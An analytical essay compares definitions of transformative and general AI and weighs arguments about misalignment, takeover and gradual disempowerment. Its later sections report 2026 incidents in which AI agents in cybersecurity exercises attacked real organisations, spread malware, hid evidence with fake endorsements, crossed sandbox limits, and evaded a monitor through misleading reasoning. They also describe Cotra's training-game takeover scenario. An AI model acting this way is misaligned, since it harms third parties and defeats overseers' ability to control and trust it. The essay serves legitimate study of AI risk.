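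Even a well-meaning system might not be welcome. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* imagines machines that behave more morally than people do and discourage our lapses, such as favouring our own tribes. Losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. But we might not want to live in what the article calls a "well-curated moral zoo", where we might not even notice the fences. Critch and Krueger's definition would not class such a system as misaligned, because humanity would survive, but people would have no way to leave the arrangement even if they later decided unanimously that they wanted to.

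## Which systems count under each definition, and do they need general intelligence?

Writers introduced most of these definitions partly to avoid assuming that dangerous AI must have general intelligence. Six imagined systems show how far they succeeded:

- A design tool proposes new catalysts and does nothing else. Chemists choose the problems and test the results, and chemistry changes more in ten years than in the previous hundred.
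- A fleet of AI remote workers does 70% of the work people can do through a computer, measured by wages, for less than people would charge. Firms assign the projects, and the wider economy has hardly changed so far.
- A replicator is a swarm of solar-powered machines that turn soil and rock into more machines. They can't reason about anything else. Someone has released them, and nobody can stop them from covering the Earth.
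- A surveillance system reads every message and watches every camera in a large country, which keeps the government in power.
- A superintelligence outdoes people at virtually every intellectual task. Its developers test it on an isolated computer and never deploy it.
- A research network consists of thousands of specialised programs from different companies. Together they have just become able to do all the human work in research, though none of them could complete a project alone.

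The table shows which systems meet which definitions, assuming that AGI and PASTA don't require robots. "Not yet" means that a system could qualify later without any change in its abilities.

| System | AGI | Transformative AI, rough definition | Transformative AI, detailed definition | PASTA | Remote-work AI | Prepotent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | No |
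| Remote workers | Doubtful | Not yet | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Replicator | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| Surveillance system | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Unused superintelligence | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Research network | Doubtful | Not yet | Not yet | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### The doubtful cells

Whether the design tool meets the rough definition depends on what the catalysts do outside chemistry. They might make fuel so cheap that people everywhere live and work differently, but a revolution confined to one science would be too small. There is some historical reason to doubt that one tool could have such a large effect. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, the later version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused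 a change as large as the industrial revolution. Even the steam engine's contribution to that revolution is disputed.

Karnofsky's detailed definition, as worded, excludes the tool because chemists still do essential parts of the research. But the tool resembles one of his own examples of transformative AI, a system that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while being limited in others.

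The remote workers count as AGI if the term requires AI to do most intellectual tasks, but not if it requires nearly all of them. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale on which "Competent AGI" is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. A fleet that did 70% of today's remote work but couldn't learn a new job would not qualify. It might not be PASTA either, since the missing 30% could include some of the work that research requires.

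The fleet could also fail the jobs description in Karnofsky's detailed definition, which covers physical work too. Suppose remote work earns 40% of the world's wages. The fleet could then do work that earns 28% of the total, below the required half. Even a fleet that could do every remote job would reach only 40%.

The replicator clearly meets the rough definition, since covering the Earth with machines would be a larger change than the industrial revolution. The detailed definition requires a technology with AI at its centre, and it is debatable whether the replicator qualifies. Most of what makes it dangerous is chemistry and engineering, and a microbe that spread in the same way would not be AI.

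Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state, but that these changes fall far short of an industrial revolution. They concede that someone could argue the effects would be much wider if surveillance led to robust authoritarianism. A regime that ruled the world for centuries might be a large enough change, but one that ruled a single country for thirty years would be too small. The surveillance system would not be prepotent in either case, because the officials who run it could switch it off, though for everyone else it might be just as inescapable as a prepotent one.

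The unused superintelligence is AGI even though it has no effect on the world. Morris and colleagues argue that the label should depend on what a system can do, since legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use. Whether it is also remote-work AI depends on its price. At $5,000 an hour, it would be too expensive for most jobs, so it would meet neither the definition of remote-work AI nor the jobs description. Whether it is prepotent depends on how it would be deployed, and the definition doesn't specify whether to consider, for example, one copy running as a chess tutor or a million copies connected to the internet.

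The research network is a collection of programs. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think a collection of programs can be an AGI, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses the trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. To count as AGI, the group would have to do this routinely across a sufficiently broad range of intellectual tasks. The research network might not be broad enough, because it could be hopeless at teaching children or running a shop. It might also be too narrow to do most remote work.

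The network's owners could presumably turn it off today, but it might design a machine that nobody could stop. Critch and Krueger leave open a similar question: if one AI system builds another that makes the Earth unsurvivable, did the first "bring about" the result? If it did, the research network could be prepotent because of what it would later build.

### What the definitions imply about one another

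None of the impact-based definitions strictly requires AGI. The replicator can't hold a conversation, but it is prepotent, and it is transformative under the rough definition. The research network is PASTA even if it can only do research. The remote workers qualify despite lacking 30% of the relevant abilities. AI could meet the jobs description by doing work that earns 51% of the world's wages.

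An AGI might not have an actual impact either, as the example of the unused superintelligence shows, but it would probably have the potential for one. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the usual definitions of AGI would likely be able to do most jobs at a reasonable cost, though he wasn't certain.

Critch and Krueger's claim that prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI holds only if "transformative" refers to potential effects. Prepotence concerns what would happen if people deployed a system, so the replicator was already prepotent before anyone released it. But it had not yet precipitated anything, so it did not meet Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

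### How general would the systems be in practice?

A definition can allow narrow systems even if nobody is likely to build one that meets it, and this seems to be true of PASTA. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's work and judges that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other tasks require things like handling samples, using specialised equipment, coordinating with colleagues and keeping track of a long project. The article concludes that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

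Some of those tasks are physical, so the argument is weaker if PASTA covers only desk work. There is also reason to expect AI to automate research before other work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that AI companies will focus on training models to do AI research. For a year or two, publicly available models would then be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be if developers gave those tasks more attention. But AI research is only one science. A system that could also do the human work in medicine, geology and materials science would need a much wider range of abilities, many of which would probably be useful in other jobs.

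PASTA would thus probably have broad abilities in practice, and remote-work AI has them by definition. Replacing "AGI" with either term therefore keeps much of the old assumption under a new name. Suppose someone gives remote-work AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks there is a 90% chance that AI able to do most remote work would be AGI. They must then give AGI at least a 27% chance of arriving by the same date. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance will reject the 30% estimate too, unless she thinks a much narrower system could do the work.

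The renaming is still useful because the new terms avoid treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for dividing systems into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead. On such a scale, the remote workers would be more general than the research network, and we wouldn't have to decide whether either is an AGI.

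The definitions of transformative and prepotent AI include narrow systems more easily, because a few abilities can have a large effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI that couldn't fold clothes or drive cars might not qualify as AGI but could still threaten national security. It recommends basing policy on specific abilities, such as expert-level virology and sophisticated cyberattacks. But threatening national security takes far less than causing a new industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who want people to take narrower systems seriously, still think a change on that scale would most likely come from AI that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether as one human-level system or many separate services. A narrow prepotent system seems even less likely, since it would have to overcome everything people did to stop it.

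### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

A broad definition makes it easier to argue that people will build the AI in question, and a narrow one makes it easier to argue that the AI will be dangerous. An argument equivocates if it uses the broad sense for the first claim and the narrow sense for the second. Here is an invented example:

1. Transformative AI will probably exist by 2050, because any of several developments would be enough, such as much better surveillance, automated research in one important field, or software that can do most jobs.
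2. Transformative AI will be able to make long-term plans and outwit the people who oversee it.
3. If its goals conflict with ours, it will prevent us from switching it off.
4. Nobody knows how to make sure that its goals don't conflict with ours.
5. So people will probably lose control of AI by 2050.

The meaning of "transformative AI" shifts between lines 1 and 2. In line 1, the term includes anything with a large enough effect. Lines 2 to 4 are about a general agent, a system that can plan and act in most areas of life in pursuit of long-term goals. One way to find the shift is to try an example in each line. A worldwide surveillance system would help to make line 1 true, but it makes line 2 false because it only searches recordings and reports what it finds.

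The missing premise is that if transformative AI exists by 2050, at least one such system will be a general agent. Adding this premise and restricting lines 2 to 4 to that agent removes the equivocation but weakens the argument. For example, if line 1 is 70% likely, and the missing premise is 60% likely given line 1, the chance of a transformative general agent by 2050 is 42%. The "probably" in the conclusion then no longer follows, even if lines 2 to 4 are certain.

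Epoch AI's argument gives the missing premise some support by suggesting that AI able to transform the economy will have a wide range of abilities. It doesn't show whether such AI is likely to have long-term goals. Basing the argument on AGI instead wouldn't solve this problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that a system could count as AGI under an economic definition and still not pursue goals autonomously.

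Müller and Cannon objected that the standard argument for existential risk similarly shifts between two senses of "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied by using one sense, skill at achieving goals, in both premises. He argued that an AI that aims only to make paperclips would rarely change that aim, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips resulted. The argument here could be repaired in a similar way by defining the system as a general agent from the start, but then the surveillance system would no longer support line 1.

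The broad and narrow senses are easy to blur, even in published work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) uses "radically transformative AI" as a more general term than AGI, then associates it with the levels of AI commonly called AGI. The broader category may turn out to contain mostly AGI, so this isn't a fallacy, but a reader could easily forget that it also contains other systems.

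Forecasters can ask about narrow and broadly capable systems separately. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Many narrow systems working side by side could meet this definition, so a single forecast date would have supported line 1 but not line 2. The survey therefore distinguished systems made for one kind of task from "broadly capable" ones and included questions about several scenarios.

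Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was entered in a prize contest whose organisers were interested in existential threats and also welcomed entries about transformative AI, human-level AI and PASTA. The paper's definition was so strict that, by its own account, many amazing developments would not count, and it allowed that "non-transformative AGI" might exist by 2043. Anyone who cites the 1% to show that AI won't be dangerous by then is applying a forecast made under a strict definition to a much looser one.

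This problem affects arguments about prepotent AI less. The replicator can't plan or deceive anyone, so line 2 is false of it, but people still can't stop it. The argument can leave out lines 2 to 4, as long as it shows that someone will build and release such a machine.

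## Does transformative AI under human direction support arguments about misalignment?

AI could transform the world while people set every goal and approved every important action. Chemists might use one program to propose catalysts, and engineers another to design power stations. If the world economy grew ten times faster as a result, these programs together would be transformative AI in Cotra's sense. But a program that only answers questions has no aims of its own, so it can't pursue unintended ones.

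Some writers think AI could remain under human direction however capable it becomes. Others think the pressures that make AI powerful will also make it act on its own. The question is difficult partly because "human direction" can mean several things. A person might approve each step in advance, or might assign a task in the morning and look at the result in the evening.

### Tools that calculate but don't act

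Karnofsky was interested in this question four years before he defined transformative AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI, objecting that it assumed AGI would be an agent, a system that acts to maximise some quantity. He suggested that AGI could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve.

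According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise a given quantity, based on the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other actions that would score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could choose the tool version wherever they could separate the calculation from what follows it, as they could with practically all software at the time. He saw no limit on how intelligent the calculation could be, so he thought an AGI in tool mode could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

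He distinguished this from an "oracle", usually imagined as an AI with goals, locked up so that it can only answer questions. An oracle might give a misleading answer if that helped it escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, didn't fully accept the distinction. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he classed Karnofsky's tools as a kind of planning oracle.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect. People could later let it skip particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore any safety theory the charity produced, so the remedy was to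 stop such people from launching agents. That may be a good answer to the charity, but it accepts that dangerous agents might exist.

His answer about data shows how a tool could gradually become an agent. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 steps a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours, a full day's work for at least four people. A company would soon be tempted to approve whole classes of steps in advance. Steps in those classes would then be carried out without anyone checking them, even though the program's calculations hadn't changed.

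Modern training weakens the proposal in another way. Karnofsky expected a tool to display its reasoning because programmers would write the instructions for doing so. By 2021 he was describing systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. Anyone who looks inside AlphaZero will find a vast set of numbers, not a rule like "control the center of the board". If one trained network produces both a plan and its explanation, people can still refuse to carry out the plan, but they can't be sure the explanation is accurate.

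### An economy of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea from a single tool to everything AI might do. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, people get the benefits of general intelligence from a large and growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, so no single system has to be able to do everything. One of these services develops new ones.

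Drexler argues that we can expect rapid progress without a self-improving agent. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research. The improvement happens across many systems, none of which has to rewrite itself. For example, a development service might build, thoroughly test and release a translation program, which need not be able to develop AI itself.

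Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. But its task is to turn one text into another, and if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translating. Drexler therefore thinks stronger optimisation usually narrows what a system does.

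Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the conclusion that people usually draw from it. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a very intelligent system can have a small goal. The usual reason for expecting AI to protect itself and acquire resources is that doing so helps with almost any goal. Drexler argues that this applies mainly to goals that are open-ended in both scope and time. For example, a program that has to translate a contract by noon gains little from continuing to exist after the deadline.

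A full set of such services would count as both PASTA and remote-work AI, and would almost certainly be transformative. If such a set is possible, then a large impact doesn't imply unintended aims.

Drexler warns that the services could empower bad actors and make dangerous general agents easier to build, and he calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also counts task-oriented agents among the services. His claim that general agents would "offer no compelling value" beyond what the services already provide is more doubtful. Someone who wants to make money with as little effort as possible may prefer one system that can take over an account and work without further instructions, even if a patient user could get the same result by combining twenty services. Some service also has to coordinate the others. If a customer asks for a company to be run profitably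 for five years, the coordinating service will need to plan over five years, however narrow the services below it are.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, and they argue that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability by withholding power from it. *AGI is not a milestone* applies this distinction to Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI". Part of that definition concerns what the system can do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, and part concerns what people let it do, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as has been the case with self-driving cars, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

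This shows that a very capable system need not be a powerful one, but not that every company and government will make the same choice. Under a potential-effect definition, a system can qualify even if people give it no power. Under an actual-effect definition, AI must have already transformed the world, so people must have either given it a good deal of power or carried out its recommendations themselves.

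In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system without agency that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the answers would be probabilities. Researchers could use the system for scientific research, including work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

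A Scientist AI that greatly accelerated research could be transformative, so it is another possible case of large impact without agency. Bengio and his colleagues offer it as a safer alternative to AI agents, but they also propose using it as a guardrail, which is useful only if somebody runs agents anyway.

### Why agents might win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The economic reason is that an agent can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. In work such as trading shares, the wait can cost more than the advice is worth. The other reason is that agents should be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. A tool that passively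 receives its data and settings can't improve itself in these ways.

The economic argument is convincing where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker where mistakes do serious harm, since a hospital may be willing to pay a surgeon to spend an hour reviewing a plan. The argument about intelligence only requires a system to make choices about its own learning, such as which paper to read next. This is far less than having plans for the outside world. Even if Branwen is right about both, competition favours agents that do what their buyers want, so the case for misalignment needs another reason why the agents' aims would be wrong.

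Cotra offered an explanation in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a single model, which she called Alex, to do a scientist's work through a computer. Her argument has three main assumptions:

- **Racing:** companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity.
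- **Training method:** human feedback on a wide range of tasks, combined with methods already familiar in 2022, is enough to produce a transformative model.
- **Naive safety effort:** companies mainly correct the bad behaviour they can see in everyday use and testing.

To score well on so many tasks, Alex would have to understand the world in detail, including the people who rate its work. Because those people make mistakes, Alex would sometimes get a higher rating by hiding an error than by admitting it, so training would favour doing whatever earns a high rating over being honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". While people could check the work, an honest Alex and one that only sought high ratings would behave in much the same way. Once many copies of Alex were doing research that nobody could follow, Alex might get higher ratings by taking control of the process that issues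 them. If it had picked up some other long-term aim in training, human control could get in the way of that too.

Karnofsky has described other aims that training might produce. A system trained to advance science might get into the habit of taking every opportunity to do so, and end up trying to fill the galaxy with research settlements. A system whose developers were trying to make money might simply seek money and power. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced many people who care more about status or enjoyment. He doesn't say how likely each of these possibilities is.

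Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumptions. Her assumption about training narrows the very broad category of transformative AI to one kind of system, a single model, called Alex, that learns to act in the world by earning its evaluators' approval. Someone who expects Drexler's AI services to drive the transition could accept everything Cotra says about Alex without expecting such a model to exist.

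### What Carlsmith adds

Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on large impact. The systems he describes have advanced capabilities, along with what he calls agentic planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategic awareness (they understand what they would gain from power over people).

A system can have some of these features without the others. Google Maps makes plans of a kind but has no understanding of power. Drexler's translator might know a great deal about how governments fall without ever making a plan to bring one down. A surveillance system could transform a society without making plans or understanding power.

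Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect all three features together. Planning and awareness are useful for many tasks, current methods may make it easiest to develop systems that have them, and they may emerge as by-products of sophistication. The table lists his six premises and the probability he gave each in 2021, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Would it follow from AI being transformative? |
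|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | Only in part, since planning and awareness are extra |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Only in part, since tools might do the same work |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | No |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do about a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | No, though damage on that scale would be possible |
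| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | No |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No, but it hardly depends on the kind of AI |

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 5%. If proof that transformative AI is coming made the first two premises certain, which is a very generous assumption, the total would rise only to about 10%, the product of the other four probabilities. Most of the doubt in Carlsmith's estimate comes from premises about how hard it is to build well-behaved systems and how well people will correct bad ones, and we learn little about either from knowing that AI will have an enormous impact.

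### Directed agents that went too far

Recent incidents provide some evidence about how agents behave when people give them a task and leave them unsupervised. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

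In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic suggested in July that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that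 the models had reasoned in a biased way that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to correction, and went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Some of the models tried to abandon the exercises, but the others kept trying to do them throughout. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. People therefore directed the models in the sense that they chose the goal, but nobody approved the individual steps during the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

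A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did involve concealment. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access for a similar exercise. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Mythos 5 took the rest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). According to The Record, when a member of the public identified malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence. It also claimed that the malware had been included by accident and arranged fake endorsements, timed to look independent.

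The deception is a problem for the idea that bounded tasks make AI safe. Drexler is right that a short task gives a system little reason to pursue long-term outcomes, but it can still give the system a reason to avoid detection while the task lasts. The deception can be explained as a way of finishing the exercise, so it doesn't show that the model had any other goal.

The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Their impact was minimal, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than the September cases. For its September report, Anthropic also gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the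 limits of their simulated workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Could people have withheld the power?

These incidents both support and challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic believes the September incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on its public models, which testers switch off for such exercises, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. So the models' surroundings mattered as much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the people running the exercises had decided to withhold internet access, and the models got it anyway because of an ordinary mistake.

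Oversight can also fail because of what the monitored model writes. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads records of past activity and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing everything as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

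### From flawed training to lasting aims

One of Anthropic's experiments bears more directly on Cotra's argument. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a good score without doing the task properly. They then gave it an exercise in which it could succeed only by attacking a simulated outside company. The reward-hacking version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

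This supports part of Cotra's mechanism, because faulty scoring in training led the model to cross boundaries elsewhere. It doesn't support the rest, because the attack was still a way to complete the assigned exercise, and nothing in the result suggests that the model would have done anything afterwards.

Her assumption of a naive safety effort is also less accurate than it was, since developers now look for these behaviours and train against them. In a simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their harmful runs are therefore hard to interpret, because the models may have correctly judged that nobody would get hurt or may have shown the same habit of finding a convenient excuse. Anthropic's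 tests before release had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was in Mythos 5, so a good score now is only moderately reassuring.

Evidence of aims beyond the task is harder to find. Anthropic has published case studies of what it calls agentic misalignment, where a model acts on its own motivation against its user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human coworker. These cases look more like the misalignment that Cotra and Carlsmith describe, because the user didn't ask for the model's aim. But a model that protects another model in one situation may not do so in the next. To count as a stable goal, the motivation would have to appear across unrelated tasks and persist when the instructions changed.

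Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky was one of the authors. The report predates the 2026 incidents and covers weaker models, so it is weak evidence about the risk now.

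### The premise the argument needs

An argument from transformative AI to the misalignment form of step 3 needs a linking premise. The premise would be roughly that some of the systems powerful enough to matter will act for long periods without anyone approving each step, and will pursue aims that nobody intended and that human correction would obstruct.

The part about acting without approval is well supported. Companies already build agents that work for a day or more, and Branwen's point about speed gives them a reason to continue. How much power those agents will have remains open. An economy could get most of its growth from Drexler's services and use agents only for small jobs, where their faults would do limited damage.

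The part about unintended aims has much weaker support if it refers to a system's ultimate aims. The September models were pursuing the aim that people had given them, and only the subsidiary aims they adopted along the way, such as getting into a particular database, were unintended. This is misalignment in a weaker sense than Cotra's argument requires, because the subsidiary aims serve no purpose once the exercise is over.

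However, a weaker premise might be enough, because a system doesn't need a lasting aim of its own if people give it a lasting task. If a company told an agent to maximise the company's market share over the next ten years, and the agent treated obstacles as Mythos 5 did, it would have a reason to resist being switched off at any point in those ten years, even though its final aim came from its owners. The incidents make this more believable than it was, but going from behaviour seen over 34 hours to ten years is a very large extrapolation, and the newer models behaved better. The weaker premise also depends on people's decisions, not just on training. A company that assigned the same work in one-day pieces, and checked each piece before assigning the next, would give the agent much less reason to resist.

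## Which risk arguments work without AI systems that have goals of their own?

Even if every AI system did what its user asked, reported honestly on its work, and had no aim beyond the task, people could still tell these systems to do terrible things. People could also each use the systems sensibly and together produce a terrible result. In the five-step argument, both possibilities belong to the part of step 3 about misuse and letting AI run badly, so neither depends on what training does to a system's aims.

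### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation. In the simplest case, one person, or one institution that acts like a single person, delegates a task to one system. They argue that if this succeeds, the situation will not stay simple for long. If the system is powerful, outsiders will want to own it or share control of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own versions. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives that lead to many people and many systems being involved.

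Having many users and many systems isn't harmful in itself, so an argument for catastrophe also has to claim that each user will act in their own interest under pressure from rivals, that the combined result will be disastrous, and that people will fail to agree on rules to prevent it. Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of the last claim. Countries agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But in the "flash crash" of May 2010, competing automated trading systems caused one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow.

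Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and she catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

Critch thinks competition between companies can work the same way. In his "Production Web" story, software that recommends profitable decisions gradually takes over the work of managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and manufacturing until they no longer need human workers or outside suppliers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies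 threaten human survival, their factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources such as farmland and oxygen.

In one of Critch's versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind, but the ending is the same. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little, because a rival would take over its role. Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems.

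The strength of the pressure depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a company's growth. Consider two companies of equal size, one of which is fully automated and grows by 10% a year. If human oversight reduces the other's growth to 9%, it will still produce 39% of their combined output after fifty years. If oversight reduces its growth to 5%, its share will be only 9%. Oversight that slows growth only slightly could thus survive competition for a long time, even before governments made it compulsory.

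The Production Web also isn't purely a case of machines doing what their users ask. In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. An honest system would tell the directors that its plans would use up the oxygen they themselves need. The ending therefore requires either unintended aims or an extraordinary failure to make a deal.

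His "flash war" is a cleaner example. Two countries build AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Both systems had only the aims their governments gave them. In another version, the system misinforms people, who then decide to retaliate, and the result is the same. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but so would a relationship in which neither country threatened to annihilate the other.

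Remote-work AI supplies the main premise of the Production Web, because it is by definition cheap enough that companies feel they must adopt it. An AGI that existed only as one very expensive system would not put them under that pressure. Companies that mine and build also need robots, which the definition doesn't cover. The flash war might need only a system that detects missiles, so its closest match is the part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition that covers autonomous weapons.

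### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without a war or any open conflict with machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims, which are roughly these:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
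3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area will spread to others, for instance when companies use their profits to influence the law.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

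The second claim matters most. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this is partly why states educated their citizens and gave them political rights.

A hypothetical budget illustrates the incentive. A government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a cruel policy drives a tenth of its workers abroad, the government loses $7 billion. Once AI does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only $5 billion, the same policy costs the government $500 million.

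Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism, but Norway shows that oil money need not have this effect, at least in a country that was already a democracy when it found oil.

People could lose economic power even if no AI seeks power. A manager who replaces ten clerks with software may be making a sensible decision, and so may thousands of other managers who do the same. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme one, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

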